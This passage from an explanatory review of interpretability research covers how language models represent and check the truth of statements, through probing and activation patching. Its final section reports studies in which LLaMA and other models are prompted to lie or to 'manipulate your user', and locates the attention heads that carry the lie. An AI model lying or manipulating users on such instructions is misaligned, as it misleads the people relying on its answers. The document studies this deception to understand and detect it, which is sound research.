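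#### How one layer can tell true from false

The simplest model in the paper has one layer with a single attention head that averages over the tokens so far, and no feed-forward part. Suppose a token attends to a subject *x* and an attribute *y*. Write *g(x)* for the correct attribute of *x*, and *g*⁻¹(*y*) for the subject that *y* belongs to. After training, attention adds a vector proportional to this:

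$$v(x,y) = \big(b\,s_{g^{-1}(y)} - a\,s_x\big) + \big(c\,t_{g(x)} - d\,t_y\big)$$

Here each *s* is a direction that represents a subject, each *t* is a direction that raises the score of an attribute as the next token, and the coefficients *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive. The subject adds the direction for its correct attribute, the attribute adds the direction for its own subject, and each subtracts its own direction.

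For France and Paris, the first two terms lie along the direction for France with opposite signs, so they cancel, and the last two cancel along the direction for Paris. For France and Rome, the four terms lie along the directions for Italy, France, Paris and Rome, so nothing cancels. If all four coefficients equal 1, the vector has length 0 for the true pair and length 2 for the false one.

A transformer normalizes its vectors, rescaling them to a standard length before using them. A true pair leaves a short vector, so rescaling enlarges its other components, including the model's prediction for the second subject, and the model becomes more confident in what it has memorized. A false pair leaves a long vector, so rescaling shrinks the prediction and makes the model less confident.

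The normalization also lets a linear probe detect truth. Without it, each token adds a fixed contribution, so any linear score is one number for the subject plus one number for the attribute. That sum has the same average over true pairs as over false ones, so no threshold can separate them. The length of the vector depends on whether the subject and attribute match, and the rescaling turns this into a difference that a linear probe can detect.

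#### Two phases of training

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer model with all parameters free, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of the texts true. Learning happened in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorized the correct attribute of nearly every subject, and it predicted that attribute with near certainty even in false texts. Little else changed until about 7,500 batches, when a linear probe could suddenly distinguish true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting the correct attribute with near certainty in false texts.

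The order makes sense, since a model can't detect a wrong attribute before it has learned the right one. Raising the share of true texts to 99.9% delayed the second phase, and removing false texts entirely prevented it.

The same two phases appeared when the researchers trained small transformers of two to nine layers on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. They also tested one consequence of the hypothesis in Llama-3-8B, an existing model trained on ordinary text. The model gave the correct ending of a third sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting its hidden states at layer 11 along the direction from false to true made the correct ending more likely, even after false sentences. So the direction affects what Llama-3-8B predicts next, as expected.

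This last result could have other explanations, since a model that simply copies the pattern of its context would also get worse after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect large models to use the exact mechanism of the one-layer model, and they describe it as one possible route. In the artificial language, "true" also means only that an attribute is the one that most often follows the subject in training.

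The hypothesis gives a reason for true and false statements to separate at the full stop, as Marks and Tegmark saw, even in plain text with no request for a verdict. The model will predict the next sentence better, whatever it is, if it has recorded whether the last one was true. But the artificial language has no full stops, and the truth signal appeared on the first attribute or on the subject after it. With several layers, the model sometimes marked truth on the attribute first and then copied it forward. The hypothesis therefore explains why a mark would exist by the time the next statement starts, but not which token should hold it.

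### The last word or the full stop?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to reading truth from the last token by default. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", the words up to "in" have no truth value. The claim becomes true or false at "Latvia", so they expect the truth signal there. Researchers who train probes on the full stop assume that the model carries this signal to the next token intact, but the architecture does not guarantee this. The assumption matters more when more words follow the claim.

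Their alternative is a probe that looks at every token of the statement and learns which ones carry the signal. During training it can choose only tokens from "Latvia" onwards. They compared it with probes that use only the last token, on 16 open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The statements were true, false or neither. Those that were neither were about invented places, such as the city of Staakess in Marbate.

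Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe did best overall. The ordinary true/false probes did moderately well on the last token and much worse when applied to every token in the sentence. The second test is hard for a last-token probe because it has to give sensible scores to words like "the" and "city", which it wasn't trained on. A simpler probe trained on the last token with all three labels performed about as well there as their own method, but fell behind on whole sentences and new topics. So the full stop did hold a usable signal in these models, though the results support a warning about probes trained on only one position.

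*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a truthfulness probe on a LLaMA model scored 0.957 at the last token, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging over all tokens lowered the score by 0.016, and taking the highest-scoring token lowered it by 0.051. This comparison has a similar limit, because the probe's direction was fitted only on last tokens, and the paper notes that a direction fitted across all tokens might do better.

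A signal read at "Latvia" reflects the identity of that word as well as the model's judgement. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured this effect by taking pairs like "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" and reading the last token with and without a full stop. With the full stop, both sentences end in the same token. Without it, one ends in "star" and the other in "planet".

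Before the first layer, a probe should do no better than guessing, because the model hasn't computed anything yet. It scores exactly 0.5 when statements end with a full stop, but without one it averaged 0.534 over six small models. That leak is small, but the full stop also changed the result when Vicidomini tested whether a single direction captures everything a full linear probe can read about truth. With the full stop, the single direction scored 0.094 below the full probe on average. Without it, the average gap was only 0.016, and one model had no gap, so someone who left out the full stop would conclude that truth takes up just one dimension in these models.

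Vicidomini, an independent researcher, attributes the narrower gap to the identity of the last word. This is plausible, since the same kind of problem produced Marks and Tegmark's cluster of statements ending in "China". But the gap would also narrow if the truth signal were cleaner on the last word. Either way, the control shows that the full stop is a better place to measure truth, not that the model preferentially stores truth there.

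The two positions are compatible. A model could judge a claim's truth at the last word and pass the result to the full stop, and group (b) in LLaMA-2-13B covers both tokens. Kumaran and colleagues found something similar for confidence, where steering the last token of the answer changed the model's stated confidence. They left that token out of their later experiments because it is part of the answer and might also store a judgement about it.

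Causal experiments could settle which token the model relies on, but the ones in this dispute don't. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered their models along the truth directions they found, and this shifted the probability of the correct ending. But they steered at the last token before the claim was complete, the "in" before "Latvia", so the experiment doesn't show whether the model later uses a truth judgment stored at "Latvia" or at the full stop.

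The choice of token matters more in text that models write themselves, because a model may give its answer in the middle of a long reply and then add several sentences of explanation, leaving the final full stop far from the claim. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) therefore uses an external algorithm to find the exact answer, and probes the token before it, its first and last tokens, and the token after it.

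## How does the model get from the words of a statement to a verdict?

A patch on "Canada" or on the full stop can change the verdict, but it doesn't show how the information reached that token. To label "Toronto is in Canada" as true, a model needs a fact about Toronto that the sentence doesn't contain, and it has to compare that fact with the claim. We can split this process into four steps.

| Step | What happens with "Toronto is in Canada" | Causal evidence |
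|---|---|---|
| Enrich the subject | Early layers add facts about Toronto to the vector at its name | Patching, on prompts where the model completes a fact |
| Retrieve the fact | Attention moves the relevant fact, the country, to a later position | Patching and blocked attention, on the same kind of prompt |
| Compare | The model checks that country against "Canada" | Patching, but mainly for conditions stated in the prompt |
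| Write the result | The model turns the outcome into the word TRUE or FALSE | Patching, in several models |

For statements about the world, the evidence for comparison is weaker than for enrichment or retrieval. Researchers have studied enrichment and retrieval for years, but mostly with prompts like "Toronto is in", where the model supplies the country, so there is no claim to check.

Producing the right answer and comparing it with the one in the text may not be separate steps. In the one-layer model that Ravfogel and colleagues built, the contributions of a subject and its correct attribute cancel out, so the model detects a match without first producing the right answer.

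### The standard account of recall

The standard account of how models recall facts dates from 2022 and 2023. Meng and colleagues, whose patching pointed to the last token of a subject's name, attributed the recalled fact to feed-forward layers at that position. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen positions and described three stages. Early feed-forward layers add many facts about the subject to the vector on its last token. Information about the relation, such as "is in", moves to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads then extract the matching fact from the subject's vector and bring it to the prompt's last token, where it becomes the answer.

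### Several routes to the same fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses patching to test whether each fact sits in a particular layer, as the standard account can suggest. The tests used LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 correctly completed prompts per model.

The researchers first looked for the earliest layer at which the subject's vector holds what the model needs to complete a statement. They copied the hidden state on "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into every higher layer at the same position, which stopped any further processing there. If the model still completed "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", the vector was ready. On average, this was after layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

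They then looked for the layers the model needed to produce its answer. They passed the subject's vector through only a few chosen layers, and gave the skipped layers hidden states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. The shortest routes they found averaged 5.9 layers in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding as a layer. A third of LLaMA's routes and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer.

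Most facts also had a second route. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into higher layers, it found a different set of layers that also worked in 80% of cases for LLaMA and 83% for Qwen. These alternative routes were longer and finished much later, on average at layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen.

In a patching grid, a strong effect at the city's name shows that later computation still uses the city's vector from that layer. It doesn't show that the model looked up the country at that layer, and the lookup may not happen in any single layer.

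A patch at the city's name can also understate how much the model depends on that name. In one test, Hochman and colleagues inserted the finished subject vector into all the higher layers but kept the counterfactual states (from the Bill Gates prompt, in the example) in the lower ones. The model failed to give the right answer in 45% of cases for LLaMA and 56% for Qwen. The finished vector was often not enough, so later tokens must also have used the subject's vector from lower layers.

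The alternative routes are less certain than the main ones. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use them in ordinary runs or they are leftovers from training that only show up under intervention. The depth of these routes depends on how the experiment fills the skipped layers. When the researchers filled them with the subject's own earlier state instead of states from another prompt, the alternative routes in LLaMA ended at layer 17.7 on average, up from 13.9.

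### The kind of answer comes before the answer

Recall also requires getting the fact to the last token of the prompt. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured when the relation, such as "capital of", and the entity, such as France, each take control at that token.

Both tests take the last token's hidden state from a donor prompt and patch it into a prompt that asks for the capital of France. In the relation test, the donor asks for the language of France, and the patch succeeds if the model answers "French". In the entity test, the donor asks for the capital of Japan, and the patch succeeds if the model answers "Tokyo". Agarwal ran both tests on eight kinds of prompt, including past tenses and chemical symbols, at every second layer. The relation or entity counted as controlling the answer from the first layer where its patches succeeded more than 40% of the time at two tested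 layers in a row.

| Model | Layers | Relation in control from | Entity in control from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The order held in all four models at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap was less stable. In Llama-3.2-3B, it shrank from 12 layers to 4 when the threshold rose to 50%.

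Agarwal also patched from a donor prompt that asks for the language of Japan. Patching the middle layers made the model answer "French", which combines the donor's relation with the recipient's country. Patching late layers made it answer "Japanese", the donor's answer.

The entity is present in the early layers, at its own token. Patching the token "France" changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases in early and middle layers, while patching the last token there almost never did. In late layers this reversed. A patch on the last token in a middle layer fails because attention heads in later layers can still read "France" from the recipient prompt, and they overwrite the donor's entity. So the donor's entity at the last token starts to determine the answer at about the layer where that token has finished reading the subject.

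These prompts don't call for a verdict, but their depths can be compared with those for true and false statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, patches at the end of the statement change the verdict in layers up to about 15 of 40, or 38% of the way up. In Agarwal's models, a specific answer didn't form at the last token until 63% to 89% of the way up. Hochman and colleagues found that the subject's vector is ready much earlier, at about 14% to 22%. A model checking a statement therefore seems able to use the enriched subject, but not to work out the country as a finished answer first.

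The patching grid suggests the same thing. A language model predicts the next word at every position, so at "in" it is already predicting a country. But "in" fell outside the groups of influential states that Marks and Tegmark found, so the verdict seems to draw on Toronto's vector more directly. The comparison is rough because it spans different models and prompts, and a patch at the end of the statement may carry the city's country rather than a truth value.

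### Is checking a fact the same as recalling it?

If a model checks statements with the same mechanism it uses to recall facts, then a model that can name the capital of France should also be able to judge "The capital city of France is Paris". Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, using 230 facts, each posed in six formats. They ran 105 checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3-7B and recorded when the model first handled each fact in each format. The table shows when it could handle at least a quarter of the facts.

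| Format | Point in training |
|---|---|
| Complete a sentence | Step 70,000 |
| Fill in a blank | Step 70,000 |
| Answer an open question | Step 85,000 |
| Choose the right answer from four | Step 99,000 |
| Choose the wrong answer from two | Step 868,000 |
| Judge a statement true or false | Last phase of pretraining, on long texts |

The model could recall facts long before it could judge statements about them. Part of the delay may come from having to learn what an instruction to answer True or False means. But the fill-in-the-blank prompts also opened with an instruction, so poor instruction-following can't fully explain the delay. The small models of Ravfogel and colleagues followed the same order, memorizing facts first and learning to separate true from false texts later.

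Even when the model could judge statements in general, it couldn't judge every fact it knew. Elhelo and colleagues found that by the time the model could handle a fact in some other format and also do true-or-false judgements, it could judge that fact in only 65% of the cases they tested.

#### Separate parameters for recalling and checking

They then looked for the parameters behind each pairing of a fact with a format, in two OLMo-2 and two Gemma-2 models. For each pairing, an optimizer searched for a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that met three conditions:

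- Removing the set ruins the answer for that pairing.
- Patching the set's activations into a prompt with the subject's name blanked out restores the answer.
- Neither intervention has much effect on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format.

The search found such sets of neurons in all four models. In OLMo-2-7B, for the official languages of countries, removing a set lowered accuracy on its own pairing by 29% to 89% and changed accuracy on the others by at most 8%. The sets for the same fact in different formats shared only about 5% of their neurons, even when the search could choose the same ones.

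So some of the parameters a model needs to judge "The capital city of France is Paris" matter little when it names the capital. Checking and recalling may still have a lot in common, because the search penalizes any component that other formats depend on and so avoids shared machinery. Elhelo and colleagues accept that other parameters may contribute in ways their sets don't capture.

True-or-false judgement was the hardest format to separate from the rest. Each set's score measures how far it fell short of the conditions on removal, with 0 for a perfectly separate set. The average was 0.25 for true-or-false judgement and 0.11 for formats where the model produces the answer itself. This could mean that checking a fact relies partly on recalling it, but the score also rises when removing a set fails to ruin its own pairing. The sets for true-or-false judgement were also fitted only on true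 statements, so a set might contain whatever makes the model say "True" about a fact without playing any part in rejecting a false version of it.

When Gemma-2-9B wrote out its reasoning before answering questions about landmarks, it lost 12% to 30% of its accuracy if the set for the format in use was removed, compared with 20% to 72% when it answered directly. But it became more sensitive to the sets for other formats. It lost 11% to 31% when the most damaging of these was removed, compared with at most 8% for direct answers. A model that reasons first seems to use more of its routes to a fact. Patching experiments on true and false statements require an immediate verdict, so they test the case in which checking is most separate from recall.

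#### The same comparison in Gemma and Qwen

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began with a different kind of judging, in which a model grades text. They used a form of attribution patching that estimates the importance of each connection between components, including connections across token positions. For each task, they traced one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for labels such as yes and no. They call the components shared by both circuits the Latent Evaluator.

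They then traced a circuit for checking factual claims from a dataset called CREAK and measured how much of the evaluator it included. The circuit included 71% to 92% of the evaluator's components in Gemma-3-12B, depending on the number of prompts and connections they used, and 36% to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B. A random set of the same size would include about 5%. Gemma therefore seems to check claims largely with the components it uses to grade text, while Qwen seems to use those components much less.

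Removing the evaluator gives a different impression. Feldhus and colleagues set its outputs to zero and measured the models' accuracy on the same claims and on a plain recall test that asked them to complete facts. As a control, they removed random components of the same number and type.

| Model and test | Intact | Evaluator removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, checking claims | 80.5% | 79.5% | 76.8% |
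| Qwen2.5-7B, checking claims | 81.5% | 84.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, recalling facts | 60.3% | 49.7% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, recalling facts | 44.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% |

Both models could check claims without the evaluator, even though most of it appeared in Gemma's claim-checking circuit. Other components may take over when it is missing, as backup heads do in other circuits. The attribution method may also have overestimated the importance of some shared components, since it only estimates the effect of a patch.

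In Gemma, removing the evaluator impaired recall more than it impaired checking. Removing only its three attention heads didn't affect recall, so the loss came from its feed-forward layers. This fits the standard account, in which feed-forward layers supply facts. In Qwen, removing ten random components destroyed recall as thoroughly as removing the evaluator did, so the test can't show whether recall depends on the evaluator, although Feldhus and colleagues conclude that it doesn't.

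Checking a claim overlaps with both recall and general judgement, to a degree that differs between models. I think the strongest evidence that checking is more than recall is that the two abilities appear at very different times in OLMo's training.

### Signals from the question and signals from the answer

A model could also get a truth signal without comparing anything, because some answers look wrong whatever the question was. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of signal in 12 models that had answered questions from four datasets. They trained a probe on each model's hidden states to predict whether its answers were correct.

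They then blocked all later tokens from attending to the question's key words, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". The probe's verdict changed for some answers, which they called question-anchored, and stayed the same for the rest, which they called answer-anchored. When they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone, the probe's output shifted a lot for the question-anchored answers and very little for the answer-anchored ones.

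In an experiment they call token patching, Luo and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the key words with those from another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe's verdict flipped much more often in the question-anchored cases, and replacing random words had a smaller effect. This check is not fully independent, because they had already sorted the cases by how the probe responded to losing the question.

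Marks and Tegmark measured whether the model itself said TRUE or FALSE, while Luo and colleagues measured whether a classifier they had trained changed its output. Luo and colleagues' result shows where the readable information about truth comes from, but not that the model uses this information to decide anything.

Question-anchored signals were more common when the model answered correctly and when the subject was well known, while answer-anchored signals were more common for obscure subjects. This makes sense if a model compares the answer with stored information about the subject when it has any, and otherwise relies on features of the answer itself.

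The Chicago and Toronto prompts both claim "Canada", so patching between them can't detect a signal that depends only on the claimed country. Patching between prompts that claim different countries could detect both kinds of signal, but then the country name also differs between the runs.

### Attention and feed-forward layers

Vicidomini compared attention and the feed-forward layers as possible sources of the truth signal in the residual stream. The comparison used 250 pairs of true and false statements and looked at the full stop in 14 small models, at the layer in each model where the truth of a statement was easiest to read. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

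Attention scored higher than the feed-forward layer in all 14 models. The scores were 0.845 and 0.734 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.895 and 0.815 in Gemma-2-2B. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B they were almost equal, at 0.865 and 0.859. The attention contribution alone was also easier to decode than the full residual stream in every model, probably because the stream carries so much other information.

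These correlational figures measure how well a simple readout can separate true from false statements. They don't test whether the model's answer depends on the contribution, and Vicidomini labels the interpretation "not yet causal".

The design also favours attention, since the feed-forward layers at the full stop can only use what attention has brought there. If a feed-forward layer at "Canada" did the comparison and an attention head then copied the result to the full stop, we would wrongly attribute the comparison to attention. We would need to patch the attention and feed-forward contributions separately at the last word to tell which one does the comparison.

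Vicidomini also reports that the feed-forward contribution starts to point against the truth direction one layer after the peak. Removing the component along this direction made truth easier to read again in 17 of 18 tests, while removing a random direction changed nothing. The experiment intervenes on the model but measures only how readable truth is, so it doesn't show an effect on the model's verdict.

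### From a verdict to a word

After a model reaches a verdict, it must still express it in the format the prompt asks for. Feldhus and colleagues tested whether the model represents the verdict separately from that format. They inserted the evaluator's activations from a prompt that called for a top rating of "5" into a yes-or-no prompt that the model would normally answer negatively. In Qwen2.5-7B, this switched the answer to the positive label in at least 99% of cases on three of the five tasks. The model never answered "5", so the activations carried a judgement and not the word from the rating prompt.

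In Gemma-3-12B, the same transfer switched only 4% of answers about whether one sentence follows from another, and 50% of answers about whether two sentences mean the same thing. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the later layers that turn a judgement into a label. They also note that a transfer could fail because the evaluator's activations are specific to the rating format.

Thavarasa and Sukumar separated the truth value from the answer word more cleanly by using donors with a reversed rule. Their prompts state the condition to be judged. The model doesn't have to recall a fact about a subject, so the experiment isolates comparing and writing from earlier steps.

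The experiment covered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B in six languages, including Tamil and Sinhala. Each of the 18 combinations of model and language had to pass a test set beforehand. The test used the layer where patching from a donor with the opposite condition changed the answer most often. At that layer, patches had to follow the truth of the condition when it disagreed with the answer word. Seventeen combinations passed. Qwen3-8B in Tamil failed because 57% of one kind of patch followed the condition, below the required 60%, but it passed at a nearby layer. In Gemma-3-4B, patching only along a learned truth direction closed 67% of the gap between the two runs, compared with 3% for a random direction.

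They also looked for a general mechanism that turns a truth value into whichever word the rule calls for, but didn't find one. They trained a small subspace of the hidden state to swap "dog" and "cat", which it did almost perfectly, but it had almost no effect on "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, it still worked for "dog" and "cat" in other languages. The writing step therefore seems tied to particular words. If the same is true of statements about the world, then a late patch on the colon shows how a model produces "TRUE" and "FALSE", but may show little about how it would produce "yes" and "no".

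A condition like "greater than 5" is much easier to isolate than a fact about Toronto, because the prompt supplies both sides of the comparison. With a fact, the model has to recall one side, and the work of Hochman and colleagues suggests that it can do so by several routes. The reversed donors would still be useful for factual statements. We could reverse the labels in the donor prompt's worked examples, so that true statements get FALSE and false ones get TRUE. If the patch at the full stop carries truth, the recipient's answer to a true statement should stay TRUE, and if it carries the label, the answer should change to FALSE.

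## Which attention heads matter when a model is told to lie?

Marks and Tegmark kept the request for a verdict fixed and changed the statement. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) instead gave LLaMA-2-70b-chat the same statement twice, telling it to be honest in one run and to lie in the other, so that a true statement got the answer "True" in the first and "False" in the second. They then copied the outputs of attention heads from the honest run into the lying run to see which heads could restore the correct answer.

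Patching can't detect what two prompts have in common, and here both contain the same statement. If a head helps the model place Toronto in Canada and works the same way whatever the instruction, patching will miss it, even if the model can't judge the statement without it. Patching can only find the components through which the instruction affects the verdict.

LLaMA-2-70b-chat has 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. It is much less capable than current models, but researchers have since repeated parts of the experiment on newer ones.

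### Getting a model to lie on request

Campbell and colleagues needed statements that the model could judge, because a wrong answer given out of ignorance isn't a lie. They took true and false statements on six topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts) and kept those that a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7b-chat, judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. They count a model as dishonest when its accuracy falls well below the 50% it would get by guessing. A model that gets only 4% right has to tell true from false about as well as one that gets 96% right, and then give the opposite answer.

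Each prompt began with a system prompt. The honest one was Meta's standard text for the model, and the main lying one described the model as "an incorrect, lying, and deceitful artificial intelligence". A user message then asked whether a statement was true or false, followed by the start of the model's own reply, such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so the model only had to supply the verdict. Without this opening, the lying model seemed biased towards "False", because it tended to put filler words before "True" and the researchers looked only at the next token. With it, the best lying prompts reduced accuracy to below 5% on both true and false statements.

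Not every model follows an instruction to lie. The same prompts worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told several newer models to assess statements incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B mostly complied, getting only 10% of simple affirmative statements right, but Llama-3.1-70B still got 60% right and Mistral-7B 92%. When a model ignores the instruction, the honest and lying runs give the same answer, so there is no difference for a patch to reverse.

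### From five layers to 46 heads

The two system prompts differ in length, so the positions in the two runs line up only when counted from the end. Campbell and colleagues patched the last 25 positions, where both prompts have the same text. They first patched the attention outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%, more than patching any other group did. When they tried groups of one to four layers, the same region stood out, especially layer 19.

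Those five layers contain 320 heads. To find the ones that mattered, the researchers patched all of them except one, measured how far accuracy fell on 50 statements about scientific facts, and repeated this for every head. For most heads, leaving one out made no difference, but leaving out any one of 46 heads lowered accuracy. These 46 make up 0.9% of the heads in the model, or about 14% of those in the five layers.

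Patching only these 46 heads gave 83% accuracy on the full set of scientific facts, compared with 64% for patching all 320. The unpatched lying model scored 4.4% on this set and the honest one 96.2%, so the smaller patch closed about 86% of the gap between them.

Patching fewer heads surprisingly worked better, and Campbell and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Patching some heads may push the model away from the honest answer, and the search did find heads whose omission raised accuracy. Alternatively, patching many irrelevant heads may add noise that obscures the useful signal. Some improvement was likely either way, because they chose the 46 heads for helping on 50 statements from the same topic, so the results on other topics are a fairer test.

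The search is also coarse. With 50 statements, accuracy can only change in steps of 2 points, so a head could make the list by changing a single answer. Leaving out one head at a time misses heads that duplicate each other. The 46 heads are enough to change most answers, but they may not be all the heads that carry the instruction.

Campbell and colleagues don't report results for 46 random heads as a comparison. Newer experiments tend to include such controls. *The Point of No Return* (2026), which patches honest activations into deceptive passages of a model's written reasoning, compares its chosen heads with equal numbers of random heads, including random heads from the same layers. It also patches in activations from unrelated deceptive texts, to check that weakening the deception requires honest activations and doesn't happen whenever the heads' outputs are replaced.

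### Other prompts and other topics

Campbell and colleagues tested the same 46 heads on four lying instructions and all six topics. The table shows the lying model's accuracy after they patched in the heads' outputs from the honest run. Before the patch, accuracy was between 1% and 30%.

| Lying instruction | Facts | Cities | Companies | Animals | Inventions | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
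| You are a lying, deceitful AI (used to choose the heads) | 83% | 69% | 72% | 64% | 40% | 46% |
| Answer in a lying manner | 98% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 89% | 91% |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | 89% | 76% | 98% | 77% | 61% | 54% |
| Manipulate your user | 78% | 55% | 61% | 62% | 39% | 37% |

Accuracy rose above 50% in 20 of the 24 cases, which the researchers treat as a sign of recovered honesty. This is a weak test, because a patch that only damaged the model would also raise accuracy to about 50%. Accuracy exceeded 75% in half of the cases, which is hard to explain as damage.

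The nearly perfect result in the second row is partly due to the wording of the reply, which began "Sure thing, I can follow your instructions". With the "easy one" opening used in the other rows, the same lying instruction gave 88% on scientific facts but only 50% on inventions and elements. The honest model also did worse with the "easy one" opening, getting 65% of the statements about elements right, compared with 89% with the other opening. So part of the failure on elements comes from the model's difficulty with the prompt, which leaves less honesty to restore.

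The patch failed more clearly on another set of prompts, where the instruction was to answer "in an inaccurate manner". With two of the three reply openings, it brought accuracy to between 28% and 53%. That instruction doesn't mention lying, and it may act partly through other heads.

Another prompt could have shown whether the 46 heads are involved in lying or only in swapping answers. It told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, without asking it to deceive anybody. If patching the same heads had restored the correct answers here too, that would have pointed to swapping. But the model mostly ignored the instruction and still got 81% to 91% of the scientific facts right before any patch, so there were few swapped answers for patching to correct.

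#### Patching a lie into an honest run

The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, copying the 46 heads' outputs from the lying run into the honest one. Here a low score means the patch made the model lie.

| Lying instruction | Facts | Cities | Companies | Animals | Inventions | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are a lying, deceitful AI | 20% | 48% | 9% | 13% | 35% | 40% |
| Answer in a lying manner | 33% | 41% | 79% | 59% | 65% | 64% |
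| Answer in a deceptive manner | 71% | 76% | 95% | 63% | 85% | 72% |
| Manipulate your user | 18% | 7% | 4% | 29% | 35% | 17% |

When the model was told to lie, patching honest values into the 46 heads was mostly enough to stop it, but patching lying values into the same heads of an honest model did not make it lie. On inventions and elements, the honest model became slightly more accurate. The lie seems to depend on these heads and on something else as well, which is the AND case from the first section.

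The instruction to manipulate the user shows the opposite pattern. Patching lying values into the 46 heads made the model lie on every topic, but patching in honest values only partly restored honesty, so other components probably carry that instruction too. For most of the prompts tested, patching had only a partial effect in at least one direction, although Campbell and colleagues conclude that their patches can fully correct the difference between the honest and lying models in either direction.

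### Where in the prompt the heads act

The results so far come from patching 25 positions at once. To find which of them mattered, Campbell and colleagues varied how many positions they patched, counting back from the end of the prompt. They used the main lying instruction and the "easy one" opening.

| Positions patched | Scientific facts | Cities | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
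| Last one | 8.8% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% | 49.1% | 24.8% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% | 49.1% | 24.8% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% | 65.2% | 43.4% |
| Last 20 | 81.1% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 72.1% |

Patching the final position alone changes almost nothing, although the model produces its answer there. Later layers can still read the effect of the lying instruction from the unpatched positions, just as they can read the recipient's information when Agarwal patches only the last token. So the 46 heads influence the answer in large part through what they write at earlier tokens, which layers above 23 then use.

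For scientific facts, accuracy jumps when the patch grows from one position to five and again when it grows from ten to fifteen, while positions six to ten add nothing. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the jumps mark where the model evaluates the statement or processes the instruction, but they don't say which words are at those positions.

We can roughly estimate which text each group of positions covers, counting back from the end. "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely" takes up about twelve tokens, so the last five would be roughly "! The statement is definitely". The five before them, which had no effect, would be "'s an easy one". Positions 11 to 15 would cover the start of the reply and most of the marker that closes the user's message, and positions 16 to 20 would cover the end of the statement. Positions 16 to 20 add 28 points for companies but only 11 for scientific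 facts and 3 for cities.

If this count is about right, most of the effect arises after the statement has ended, at tokens that carry little meaning of their own. This resembles how models store information on full stops and line breaks, except that here the information concerns the instruction. The sweep doesn't isolate each position's contribution because every patch includes all the later positions. Positions six to ten might matter if the last five stayed unpatched.

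Later work on a newer model points to the same part of the prompt. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" with an instruction to lie. They looked at the formatting tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. Around layer 10, these tokens attended to the subject of the question, "Australia", and around layers 11 and 12 to words such as "lie". Around layer 13, the final token read the result from them. Blocking any of these steps made the model worse at lying. Disabling the same tokens' feed-forward or attention outputs had much less effect when the model was answering honestly.

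Huan and colleagues also searched for individual heads by setting their outputs to zero instead of patching them. They first found the head whose removal most reduced lying, then the head that reduced it most when removed along with the first, and so on. Removing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to the model's ordinary error rate. In layers 13 and 15, the two they examined head by head, only a few of the 64 heads mattered. Unlike testing each head alone, this search accounts for heads that duplicate one another.

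### Where the verdict reverses

Campbell and colleagues had a second reason to focus on layers 19 to 23. They trained probes on the output of each attention head at the last position to predict whether the statement was true. They then tested the probes trained on honest runs on lying runs, and vice versa. Before about layer 23, a fair number of probes transferred well, some with 90% accuracy. In later layers, the accuracy of many probes fell, in some cases to 10%. Accuracy that far below chance means the heads still distinguished true statements from false ones, but with the sign reversed. The weights of the honest and lying probes fit this pattern, pointing in similar directions in the early-middle layers and in opposite directions later.

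This would make sense if the model first estimated the statement's truth the same way under both instructions, then negated the result around layers 19 to 23 when told to lie. In the workshop version of *Localizing Lying in Llama*, removing linear information about truth from the hidden states pointed to the same five layers.

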